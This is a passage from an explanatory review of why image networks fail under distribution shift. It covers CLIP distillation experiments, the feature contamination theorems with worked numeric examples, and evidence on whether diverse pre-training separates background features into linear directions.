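When Uselis and Oh instead trained the classifiers on plenty of shifted Waterbirds data, the one using the final representation reached 93.9% and the one using the layer before it reached 94.0%. The final representation still contained the information, but a classifier trained on biased data used it less well. One reason may be that images from rare groups move further from their training counterparts in the final representation than in earlier ones.

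### When a larger stock helps

The idea that pre-training supplies more features fits shifts where the test requires a feature that a network doesn't need in order to fit the task's data. It also fits the gains from joining networks. It doesn't explain robustness when the fine-tuning data favours the wrong feature. CLIP presumably has features for both hair colour and gender, but that didn't make it robust when Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on CelebA.

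Reweighting existing features does little to improve accuracy on renditions. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on photographs and artificially stylised copies, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R only from 23.8% to 27.2%. In Uselis and Oh's experiments, using earlier layers improved ImageNet-R accuracy by an average of just 0.34 points. ImageNet networks may lack good features for drawings and paintings. If so, including drawings in pre-training helps partly by adding those features, and the two explanations overlap.

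Pre-training on more classes did not make networks more robust in Ramanujan and colleagues' wildlife task. This is a problem for the simplest version of the explanation, because more classes should require more features. Perhaps the extra classes reused the same features, but none of these studies compares the features that networks learn from varied and uniform datasets of the same size.

A useful feature can also fail if the network mixes background information into it. Networks trained on narrow data to copy a robust model's representations can still do badly under distribution shift, even though those representations contain the features they need.

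## Why does training on narrow data attach irrelevant features to useful ones?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, tested whether a network could learn CLIP's robust features from ImageNet photographs alone. They used a form of *distillation*, with a trained CLIP model as the *teacher* and a *student* network that had the same architecture but random initial weights. For each ImageNet training image, they trained the student to reduce the squared distance between its representation and the teacher's. They then fitted a linear probe to each network with ImageNet's labels and compared the probes on shifted test sets.

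If ImageNet training fails to produce robust features only because class labels don't reward them, distilling CLIP into a student network should fix the problem. The student learns its features without labels, by being trained to reproduce CLIP's whole representation, including whatever a probe on CLIP uses to recognise sketches.

Distillation closed only about half the gap. The table compares the results for one CLIP model, RN50x4, with OpenAI's figures for ResNet-101, which has the same ImageNet accuracy. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gap between ResNet-101 and the teacher the student closed.

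| Test set | ResNet-101 | Student | CLIP teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.3% | 76.2% | no gap |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 60% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 42.7% | 48.7% | 63% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 20.6% | 35.7% | 54% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 49.2% | 64.8% | 42% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 29.2% | 42.2% | 24% |
| Average of the five shifts | 32.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 47% |

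The comparison with ResNet-101 is rough, because the networks differ in design and different groups tested them. The comparison between student and teacher is cleaner. In all four pairs of ResNets, the student's ImageNet accuracy was within 0.6 points of the teacher's, but its average accuracy under shift was about 8 to 12 points lower. In a fifth pair, which used a vision transformer, the student was also 5.8 points less accurate on ImageNet.

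Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other tasks. For iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, the teacher was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. They scored that task with macro F1, which gives every species equal weight.

| Task | Student, ID | Teacher, ID | Student, OOD | Teacher, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 98.28% | 98.22% | 89.83% | 92.88% |
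| DomainNet, tested on sketches (accuracy) | 77.91% | 87.02% | 64.78% | 82.58% |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 32.32 | 49.30 | 13.83 | 32.46 |

The student matched the teacher in-distribution only on Camelyon17. It scored three points lower on the new hospital's slides, a small gap given how widely Zhang and Bottou's scores on this test varied between training runs. On DomainNet and iWildCam, the student was also worse in-distribution, so its lower score under shift may just mean that it learned the task less well. The ImageNet results are therefore the main evidence.

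### What the failed copies show

Other distillation studies partly support this. *Leveraging Vision Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification* (Addepalli, 2024) reports that simple distillation from a model like CLIP greatly improves a student's in-distribution accuracy but does not pass on the teacher's out-of-distribution generalisation when labelled images are limited. The proposed remedy is to start with a pre-trained student, align the teacher's features with the student's, and then distil them, which preserves much of what the student learned in pre-training.

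Popp et al. (2024), in *Feature Distillation Improves Zero-Shot Transfer from Synthetic Images*, had more success with copying. They trained small students on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. Matching only the teacher's image features, with no captions in the loss, made the students more robust to spurious features and corrupted images. Some students with up to 92% fewer parameters than their teacher came close to its performance on six specialised classification tasks. *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability* also reports that students generalise better when they imitate the teacher's representations more closely, although "out-of-distribution" there means new classes, not new styles.

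These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose student models also gained a good deal from copying CLIP. But why didn't the student models gain more?

One possible reason is that many functions match CLIP's representations on photographs but not on sketches, so photographs don't determine what the student should do with drawings. CLIP saw millions of drawings in pre-training, but the student saw very few. In the first table, the student closed 63% of the gap on ObjectNet's photographs but only 24% on sketches, which fits this explanation. The experiment shows that good targets on narrow data are not enough, but it doesn't identify what goes wrong inside the student.

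### Learning a feature that is unrelated to the label

Researchers usually attribute such failures to spurious correlations. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version of this account in which ordinary training learns both the spurious features and the ones that keep working under shift. It learns the spurious ones faster when their correlation with the label is stronger. On this account, a background feature uncorrelated with the label should do no harm.

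Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a non-linear network learns background features along with core ones even when the background is independent of the label. They call this *feature contamination*, and it is also known as *feature accompaniment*.

Their data has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a sum of feature vectors:

x = Σ y zⱼ mⱼ (over the core features) + Σ zⱼ mⱼ (over the background features)

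The vectors mⱼ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Each zⱼ is an independent random number between 0 and 1 that gives the strength of feature j in an input. The core part changes sign with the label, so it identifies the class. The background part has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. Under distribution shift, the core features behave as before, but the background values become negative.

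In the earlier example of cats and dogs photographed only by day, brightness could be such a background feature, positive in daylight and negative at night. A classifier that used only the core directions would work as well at night as by day.

The network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

h(x) = Σ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x)

ReLU(u) is u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so a neuron is either *active*, with a positive output, or silent. Each output weight aₖ is +1/m or −1/m at random and stays fixed. Neurons with a positive output weight therefore favour class +1, and the others favour class −1. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, trains the hidden weights wₖ to reduce the hinge loss

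max(1 − y h(x), 0)

with a small amount of weight decay. The loss on an example is zero once the network's output for the correct class reaches 1.

### How one neuron picks up the background

An example changes the weights of a neuron that favours class +1 only if the neuron is active on that example and the example's loss is still above zero. The change is then proportional to y x, so examples from class +1 add their input to the weights and examples from class −1 subtract theirs.

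Both changes increase the weight of a core feature, because its value is negative in class −1, so subtracting it adds to the weight. A background feature has a positive value in both classes, so class +1 raises its weight and class −1 lowers it.

Let p₊ and p₋ be the fractions of each class on which the neuron is active, and let μ be a feature's average strength. With equally common classes, the average push on the weights is approximately

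core: ½ (p₊ + p₋) μ

background: ½ (p₊ − p₋) μ

multiplied by the step size and 1/m. This simplified version assumes that every example still has some loss, and that a single feature's strength has little influence on whether the neuron is active. The table uses μ = 0.5 for both features.

| Neuron | Active on class +1 | Active on class −1 | Push on core weight | Push on background weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
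| ReLU, not yet selective | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| ReLU, fairly selective | 90% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| ReLU, fully selective | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear | always contributes | always contributes | 0.50 | 0 |

At first the neuron responds about equally to both classes, so their updates to the background weight cancel. Its core weight still grows, which makes it respond more to class +1 and less to class −1. Soon it stops activating on most class −1 examples, so they no longer cancel the updates from class +1. When the neuron activates on 90% of class +1 examples and 10% of class −1 examples, the background weight grows four fifths as fast as the core weight, even though the background is unrelated to the class.

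When neurons can be inactive, a neuron's background weight becomes positive whichever class it favours, although its core weight becomes negative if it favours class −1. In a linear network, neurons are never inactive, so both classes always contribute and their pushes on the background weight always cancel.

### The four theorems

Zhang and colleagues turn this argument into four theorems about large networks. Let d₀ be the number of features, d the dimension of the input and η the step size. All four hold with high probability over the random initial weights.

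The first theorem states that neurons become selective. After a certain number of steps, a constant fraction of the m neurons favour a given class y and satisfy

Pr(w·x ≥ 0 | class y) = 1 − O(1/√d₀)

Pr(w·x ≥ 0 | other class) = o(1)

As the number of features grows, the probability that a neuron activates approaches one for inputs from its own class and zero for inputs from the other class. Zhang and colleagues call this *activation asymmetry*.

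The proof tracks the constant fraction of neurons whose random initial weights already give a positive average response to the class they favour. A neuron's response is a sum of many independent terms, so it is roughly Gaussian, and the probability that the neuron is active depends on its average response divided by the standard deviation. Each training step raises the neuron's average response to its own class by an amount on the order of ηd₀/m. The step also lowers its average response to the other class by a similar amount multiplied by the probability that the neuron is active on that class, so the decline continues until the neuron is almost never active on it.

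The second theorem gives the size of the weights. After a number of steps on the order of m/(ηd₀), a constant fraction of neurons favouring class y satisfy

Σ μⱼ (w·mⱼ) over the core features = y × Θ(1)

Σ μⱼ (w·mⱼ) over the background features = Θ̃(1)

Θ(1) means that a quantity stays between two positive constants as the network grows, and the tilde means that this holds up to logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, the background contributes as much to the neuron's average response as the core features do. The theorem assumes that d is larger than d₀², so neurons become selective well before their weights reach this size. Most of the weight growth therefore happens while the pushes on the background are unbalanced.

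The third theorem describes the result:

ID risk ≤ o(1)

OOD risk = Θ̃(1)

"Risk" here is the average hinge loss. The network fits the training distribution almost perfectly, but its loss under shift does not approach zero.

For the fourth theorem, Zhang and colleagues remove the ReLU and keep everything else the same. Every neuron's weight on every background feature then satisfies

|w·mⱼ| ≤ Õ(1/√d)

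which is about as small as the random initial weights. A linear network is therefore free from feature contamination. This also means that the linear networks in Kumar and colleagues' theory of fine-tuning could not have shown the effect, so feature distortion and feature contamination are separate problems.

### What happens when the background changes

A hypothetical network with two neurons shows how contamination does damage. The first neuron counts towards class +1 and has a weight of 2 on the core feature and 1.6 on the background, the four-fifths ratio from the table above. The second counts towards class −1 and has a weight of −2 on the core feature and 1.6 on the background. The network's output is the first neuron's activation minus the second's. An example from class +1 with a core value of 0.5 gives these results:

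| Background value | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (typical in training) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A stronger background does no harm, because it raises the activation of both neurons and the increases mostly cancel. A negative background lowers the activation of the neuron that should respond, which eventually stops activating. The core feature is still present in the image, but the network's output no longer depends on it.

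Retraining the last layer can't repair the final case, because both neurons output zero for both classes, so a new classifier couldn't tell the classes apart. At a background value of −0.5, the two classes still produce different activations, and a new last layer could amplify the difference. The Waterbirds networks of Kirichenko and colleagues only needed new last-layer weights because their features were mostly intact.

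The table also shows a limit of the third theorem. At −0.5 the hinge loss is high, but the output is still positive, so the classification is correct. A network with high OOD risk may therefore have become much less confident without making many mistakes. The theorem covers only two classes. With many similar classes, as in ImageNet, a small margin is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

### How much depends on the assumptions

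The model assumes that background features have a non-zero average, μ. If μ is zero, the push on the background, ½ (p₊ − p₋) μ, is also zero, however selective the neuron is. Subtracting the average training input from every example would therefore remove the main cause of contamination in this model. Images are commonly prepared this way, so the theorem has little bearing on the raw pixels that enter a real network.

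It may be more relevant to later layers, which often receive the outputs of ReLU neurons. These outputs are never negative, so their average is usually positive even when the pixels are centred.

The network in the theorems has no biases, but adding them wouldn't solve the problem either. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's response, so it behaves like a feature whose value is always 1. For the neuron active on 90% of one class and 10% of the other, the bias would get a push of 0.40. The background feature would still get its own push of 0.20, so the background isn't only substituting for a missing bias.

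The assumption that the background changes sign is a stronger one, and it means the theorem analyses a particularly harmful case. In the two-neuron example, the loss stays at zero if the background disappears, and rises only if the background becomes negative. In a deeper layer, the output of a single ReLU neuron can fall to zero but can't become negative, although a combination of several neurons can. The damage from a real shift therefore depends on how far it moves the background, and in which direction.

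The fixed output layer seems to matter less. It makes the proof easier, and Zhang and colleagues tested the effect without it in simulations. Their basic simulation used 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 neurons. All feature strengths ranged from 0 to 1 in training, but the background strengths ranged from −1 to 0 in the test. As predicted, the ReLU network's training loss soon approached zero, while its weights on the background features grew and its loss under shift stayed high. A linear network's background weights did not grow, and its loss became small on both distributions.

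They then trained both layers, added biases and replaced plain gradient descent with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. They also made the task non-linear by drawing core features from a ball of radius 1 for one class and radius 2 for the other. The network learned the background with all four activation functions they tried (ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh). Sigmoid and tanh neurons never switch off completely, so contamination requires only that a neuron respond more steeply to changes in its input for one class than for the other, not that it have an exact cut-off at zero.

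In another simulation, which is closer to the CLIP experiment, the network had to output the strengths of all 32 core features instead of a label. These targets contain no information about the background, and a network that computed them correctly would be robust to the shift. The ReLU network still put weight on the background and had a high loss under shift. This makes contamination a plausible reason for the students' failure, although the theorems cover only classification.

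Two other assumptions seem less important. The first is that the core features outnumber the background features by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the problem. The proof requires this, but the effect also appeared in the simulation with 32 of each. The second is that the features are perpendicular, so that the network can't learn the background merely because it overlaps with the core. Zhang and colleagues say their results extend to overlapping features, and to data in which some background features are spuriously correlated with the label. Contamination and spurious correlation can therefore occur together, which makes them hard to tell apart in ordinary photographs.

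### Evidence from deep networks

The theory predicts that neurons in trained networks respond strongly to a few classes and weakly to the rest. Zhang and colleagues measured this in the CLIP students with a *selectivity* score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ̄) / (|μ_max| + |μ̄|)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ̄ is its average over all classes. They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A neuron that averages 0.9 for its best class and 0.1 overall has a selectivity of 0.8. If a shift lowers the activation for its best class to 0.5 and leaves the overall average at 0.1, its selectivity falls to 0.67.

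The students' neurons were considerably more selective than those of untrained networks, and their selectivity fell on shifted images. Both results fit the theory, but we would expect selective neurons in any network that has learned to recognise classes, and their selectivity would fall if the shift made recognition harder for any reason.

The layer-by-layer results are also mixed. In the early blocks of a ResNet-50, the neurons' activity became uneven across classes only after training. In the later blocks, and in every block of a vision transformer, it was already uneven with random weights. Training can't be the only cause of the unevenness there, but the push on the background requires only that the unevenness exist, whatever its cause.

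Zhang and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction. The student relied mainly on the object in familiar kinds of image from DomainNet, but the object contributed less in unfamiliar kinds. It also contributed less when they changed only the style of familiar images and left the shapes in place. Contamination would explain this, because a change in the background should weaken the response of the neurons that detect the object. But there is a simpler possible explanation, which is that the student recognised objects partly by colours and textures that the new style removed.

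Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a brick-red border around CIFAR-10 training images, without covering any of the original picture. They trained one ResNet-32 on these images and another on the originals, then visualised what the filters in a late layer responded to. The filters of the network trained on bordered images contained clearly more red. Because the border was unrelated to the class, a spurious correlation doesn't explain why the network learned it.

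This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect in a deep network, but it has two weaknesses. The visualisation method required *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it, and ordinary training might produce different filters. The experiment also examined only what the filters look like, and didn't measure how much accuracy the network loses when the border changes colour, which is what matters for robustness.

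There is strong evidence that contamination can happen, but weaker evidence that it causes much of the gap between CLIP and its students. A decisive experiment would have to vary a background feature that is independent of the label, measure how strongly the network's neurons respond to it, and check whether that response predicts the loss of accuracy under distribution shift.

### Preventing contamination

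In the data model, the core features span a subspace that contains no background, so one remedy is to change the network's weights only within that subspace, which would keep its features free of background. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work improved OOD generalisation by projecting a network's representations onto certain subspaces. But finding the right subspace without knowing which features are core remains an open problem.

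The formula for the background push suggests that varying the background in the task's own data would also help. If half the cats and half the dogs appeared at night, the average brightness would be about zero in both classes, and the push would largely disappear. Narrow data does harm in this model because the background always lies on the same side of zero, even though it never predicts the label. Although no experiment has tested the connection, this could help explain why adding clip art and paintings to the training data made networks better at recognising sketches, while adding more classes of photograph made little difference.

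Pre-training may work differently, since the fine-tuning data is often as narrow as before. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that diverse pre-training leads the network to represent background features linearly rather than remove them. This would keep the background features from becoming entangled with the core ones.

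## Does diverse pre-training separate irrelevant features into linear directions?

Zhang and colleagues write that diverse pre-training *linearises* irrelevant features, but they don't define the term formally. On the most natural reading, the representation becomes *linearly factored*, or a sum of one vector for each concept in the input. A linear classifier could then use the core features and ignore the background, even when the task's data is too narrow to teach a network trained from scratch to do so.

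### Why a separate direction does no harm

Suppose an image has a core feature of strength c and a background feature of strength b, and the network represents it as

r = c u + b v

where u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (−0.6, 0.8) are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A classifier with weights u gives the score u·r = c, whatever b is. The table compares this representation with the two contaminated neurons from the earlier example, which have weights of 2 and −2 on the core feature and 1.6 on the background.

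| Core | Background | Linear representation | Score | Two ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.10, 0.70) | 0.5 | (1.8, 0) |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.70, 0.10) | −0.5 | (0, 1.8) |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | (0.85, −0.30) | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | (0.05, −0.90) | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

As before, the two neurons stop encoding the class when the background falls to −0.75. The linear representation also changes a lot, but only along v, which doesn't affect the classifier's output.

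Training also has to find those weights. The classifier's weight along v stays small if b is independent of the label, as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem about linear networks, but grows if b predicts the label in the task's data. The conjecture therefore fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that pre-training helped with unfamiliar tints but not with tints that fine-tuning had linked to particular classes.

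The two directions also need to be nearly perpendicular. If the cosine between u and v were 0.6, a classifier with weights u would give the score c + 0.6b. If b hardly varied in the task's data, nothing in training would reveal this dependence on b.

### Erasing the background instead

An older approach tries to make representations *domain-invariant*, where a domain is a kind of image, such as photographs or sketches. A domain-adversarial network has one classifier that predicts the class and another that predicts the domain. The shared features learn to minimise

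class loss − λ × domain loss

while the domain classifier tries to reduce its own loss. If the features of photographs and sketches become indistinguishable, the reasoning goes, a classifier that works on photographs should work on sketches too.

This can go wrong if the network matches sketches of dogs with photographs of cats. The two domains then look identical, but the classifier mislabels the sketches. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones et al., 2022) describes this as a well-known drawback of the method.

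Invariance can also destroy useful information in a pre-trained model. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that enforcing invariance on CLIP gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. Their method adds a second output to CLIP's image network and trains it to recognise styles, using 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. It also penalises correlation between this output and the one that CLIP uses for classification. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Their method did better than existing ones on the datasets least like ImageNet, and about as well on the rest.

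*Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) describes a similar method, which trains the final linear layer to be perpendicular to domain-specific activations. Both methods keep the background information but stop the classifier from using it. Their results show that this can be a good way to fine-tune, but not that pre-training had already put the background in a separate direction.

Kempf and colleagues found with doodles that making final representations more alike is not always enough either. They concluded that styles have to share features in the network's intermediate layers. This is compatible with linearisation, since two styles could share the direction for "dog" and still differ along another direction.

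### The evidence from CLIP

A linear classifier should easily recover the domain from a robust network's representation if robustness comes from linearisation, but the domain should be hard to recover if robustness comes from invariance, which erases it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on everything except the sketches and fitted linear probes to two frozen CLIP models on the same images. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation to identify each image's domain.

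| Network | ID accuracy | Accuracy on sketches | Domain-classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.68% | 91.59% | 0.06% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.35% | 85.67% | 0.19% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the task | 99.28% | 76.47% | 1.02% |

An image's domain was easier to identify from the representations of more robust networks. In a two-dimensional plot, CLIP's representations of sketches were clearly separate from its representations of other images, while the task-trained network's were mixed together. This is evidence against the idea that CLIP is robust because its representation is domain-invariant.

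The domain-classification result is much weaker evidence for linearisation. All three error rates are low, and the classifier identified the domain about 99% of the time even with the least robust network. Domain classification can also succeed when the features are badly contaminated. In the two-neuron example, the activations add up to 1.8 under the training background and 0 under the shifted one, so a linear classifier can identify the background perfectly even though the class is lost.

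CLIP and the task-trained network also differ in much more than the diversity of their data. CLIP learned from captions, using a different objective and far more images. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the task-trained network started from random weights or from ImageNet pre-training.

CLIP had probably seen many sketches, too. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2023 pruning experiment as evidence against prior exposure, but later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues weakens that argument for drawings and paintings.

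Zhang and colleagues also argue that if different features use different neurons, each image should activate more neurons in total. They compared a CLIP ResNet-50 with the student trained to copy it, which had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (69.85% against 70.37%). In the first block of layers, CLIP's neurons were considerably more active on average than the student's.

One could also argue the opposite, because more inputs can activate a neuron that responds to both an object and its background. Also, the early layers of an image network mostly detect simple patterns such as edges and colours, so their activity is weak evidence of how the final representation separates objects from styles.

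### How contrastive learning can separate class from domain

Shen and colleagues explain how pre-training could produce this separation. They pre-trained networks on unlabelled images from two domains, then fine-tuned them on labelled images from only one. Their main pre-training method was SwAV, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image.

The table compares its accuracy on the unlabelled domain with that of a domain-adversarial network that uses the same image alterations. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the domains are different subtypes of the same classes. The last column shows the results after adding unlabelled images from related domains.

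| Dataset | Domain-adversarial | SwAV | SwAV with extra domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of 12 pairs | 45.81% | 44.91% | 51.73% |
| Living-17 | 71.29% | 75.12% | 82.00% |
| Entity-30 | 57.52% | 62.03% | 65.90% |

SwAV did about as well or better without making the domains alike. On DomainNet, classifiers telling two domains apart misclassified about 8% of images with SwAV's features and 14% with the domain-adversarial network's. The gains in the last column suggest that variety helps, although the extra domains also added images.

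A toy example with four images shows how this can work. The alterations, such as cropping and recolouring, can make a sketch of a clock look a little like a photograph of a clock, or a little like a sketch of a butterfly. Let ρ be the weight of the connection between images of the same class and domain, α the weight for the same class in different domains, β for different classes in the same domain, and γ for images that differ in both. Contrastive learning arranges the images along the strongest patterns in these connections, which have the strengths

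domain: ρ − α + β − γ

class: ρ + α − β − γ

interaction: ρ − α − β + γ

There is also a constant pattern, which gives the network no information. The table shows each pattern's sign for each image, and its strength for two invented sets of weights with ρ = 10 and β = 4.

| | Domain | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | + | + | + |
| Butterfly sketch | + | − | − |
| Clock photograph | − | + | − |
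| Butterfly photograph | − | − | + |
| Strength if α = 3, γ = 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Strength if α = 1, γ = 3 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose the network can keep the constant and two other patterns. If it keeps domain and class, a classifier trained on the two sketches can only use the class pattern, because both sketches have the same domain value. It therefore gets the photographs right too. If the network keeps domain and the interaction instead, a classifier trained on the same sketches gets both photographs wrong, even though the domain is just as easy to identify.

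Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for many classes. If ρ is larger than α and β, and both are larger than γ, then with enough images a linear classifier trained on one domain has low error on the other. Another linear classifier can identify the domain from the same features.

In SwAV's representations, the direction that separated classes was almost perpendicular to the one that separated domains, with an average cosine of about 0.02. This is weak evidence of separation, because two random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about the same size. The better evidence is that classifiers trained separately on the two domains had similar weights, with a cosine of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet. Both values are well above chance but far from 1, so the domains only partly share class directions.

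To test what happens when fewer images connect the domains, Shen and colleagues also pre-trained only on the images whose domain was easiest to identify. Accuracy on the unlabelled domain was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size. This suggests that diversity could help by making a dataset more likely to contain images that fall between two styles.

The theory requires pre-training to include unlabelled images from the test domain, so it describes one way a network could use prior exposure to that domain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large-scale pre-training separates features in a similar way without training specifically on the test domain. Results on PACS can't establish this if CLIP's pre-training data included sketches like those in the test.

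### Why the choice of linear classifier matters

*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen et al., 2022) distinguishes *linear separability*, where a linear classifier can tell groups of images apart, from *linear transferability*, where a linear classifier trained on one domain also works on another. For example, a network might perfectly separate two dog breeds and two cat breeds, but arrange them so that a classifier trained to tell dogs from cats on one breed of each fails on the other two.

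They prove that transfer can occur when images connect much more strongly to their own class in the other domain than to different classes there. Unlike Shen and colleagues' proof, theirs does not need the connections to follow a neat symmetrical pattern. It uses a classifier that gives class i the score

f(x)·Σᵗ⁻¹bᵢ

where f(x) is the image's representation, bᵢ is proportional to the average representation of class i in the labelled domain, and Σ is the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over the unlabelled images. With t = 1 the classifier compares each image with the class averages, and a larger t gives more weight to the directions in which representations vary most.

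| Classifier | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| Class averages, t = 1 | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| Class averages, t = 2 | 72.0% | 65.1% |

All three classifiers use the same frozen features and labels, so the gap of 17 to 19 points between the first and last rows comes from the classifier. This matters for the conjecture because a representation can contain directions that transfer well while an ordinary linear probe relies on different ones.

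### Taking CLIP's representation apart

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) looked for separate features inside CLIP. In a vision transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. Each attention layer's output is a sum over several *heads*, which gather information from different parts of the image. CLIP's final vector is therefore close to a sum of contributions from individual heads, apart from a normalisation step.

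CLIP puts images and text in the same space, so the team could describe each head's contribution with the texts that best matched its variation. Some heads dealt mainly with one property, such as colour, shape, texture, number or location. Others had no clear role.

The team then used these roles to reduce CLIP's dependence on backgrounds in Waterbirds. They replaced the output of each location head with its average over many images, so it no longer varied with the image. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. For comparison, they did the same with ten random heads and reported the best of five trials.

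| Heads averaged | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLIP, ViT-L/14 | CLIP, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

This is more direct evidence than domain classification, because removing some background information made CLIP better at recognising the birds, so the information about birds must have been at least partly separate from the background information. But the benefit was small for the largest model, and removing random heads would have given ViT-L/14 10 of the 25 points it gained.

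Every vision transformer of this design has such a sum, even with random weights, so the sum is not evidence of linearisation. Each head's contribution is a non-linear function of the image, so it could still mix an object with its background. Gandelsman and colleagues did not make the same measurements on a network trained on narrow data, so their results don't show whether diverse pre-training produced the specialised heads.

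### What would refute the conjecture

A later experiment on small language models comes closer to a controlled test. *Facts in Stats* describes training them on artificial sequences that combine 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, with ten background patterns. Each fact appeared with one pattern in the low-diversity data and with nine in the high-diversity data. The test paired facts with patterns they had never appeared with in training.

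The team froze the features of a high-diversity model and retrained only its last linear layer on low-diversity data. The model still generalised perfectly. Retraining just the last layer of a low-diversity model on high-diversity data improved its generalisation only slightly. Training the whole high-diversity model further on low-diversity data damaged its features.

A linear layer trained on narrow data ignored the irrelevant patterns, as the conjecture would predict. But the high-diversity model had already seen most of the tested combinations, and the team did not measure whether it represented facts and patterns as separate vectors.

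An accurate linear probe is not enough to show that pre-training has separated a feature into a linear direction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 neurons. This is possible because, with enough random non-linear features, some linear combination of them will match almost any smooth quantity.

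A stricter test is to fit a probe on images in one style and apply it to images in another. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes of people and animals in two styles, keeping the positions the same, and fitted probes to predict those positions from the features of DINOv3, an image network pre-trained without labels. The average correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for an untrained network. Pre-training therefore produced directions that still partly predict position when the style changes, but the study did not vary the diversity of the pre-training data.

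Paired drawings like these would also allow a direct test of the conjecture. Let f(c, b) be the representation of content c in style b. If content and style each add their own vector, then for any two contents and any two styles

D = f(c, b) − f(c′, b) − f(c, b′) + f(c′, b′) = 0

For the two contaminated neurons in the first table, D is (1.8, −1.8), while for the linear representation it is zero.

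Researchers would train identical networks on the same number of images of the same contents, varying only the number of styles. Every style would be equally common in every class, and no network would see the test style or anything close to it. The researchers would then freeze each network, fit a linear classifier on one style and test it on the unseen style. They would also measure the ratio of the size of D to the difference between two contents in the same style, and compare it with the ratio for an untrained network.

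The conjecture predicts that as the number of styles increases, D shrinks, the style remains easy to identify and accuracy on the unseen style rises. If accuracy rose while D stayed the same, diversity would be helping in some other way. If the style became impossible to identify, the older idea of invariance would be closer to the truth. If D shrank without any gain in accuracy, pre-training would be linearising the background, but that would not be what makes the network robust.

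## Does more varied training data produce linear representations, and do these generalise?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) ran an experiment close to the test just described. They trained networks on images that combine two concepts, such as colour and shape, and varied how many of the possible combinations appeared in training. They then tested the networks on new combinations of familiar colours and shapes, not on a new style.

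If two concepts each have n possible values, their combinations form an n-by-n grid. Each value appears in k combinations during training, so training covers nk cells and the test covers the other n(n − k). With ten digits, ten colours and k = 4, each digit appears in four colours during training, and the test covers the remaining 60 combinations. Other properties, such as position and rotation, vary within each cell. The main network was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, with a separate linear output for each concept.

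The team used the test set to choose when to stop training. This makes the scores somewhat optimistic, but it also means that a poor stopping point can't explain the failures.

### More images or more combinations

When each concept had three values and training included two combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had seen and much worse on the rest. On coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by around 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one concept fell relatively little, in some cases by only 3%.

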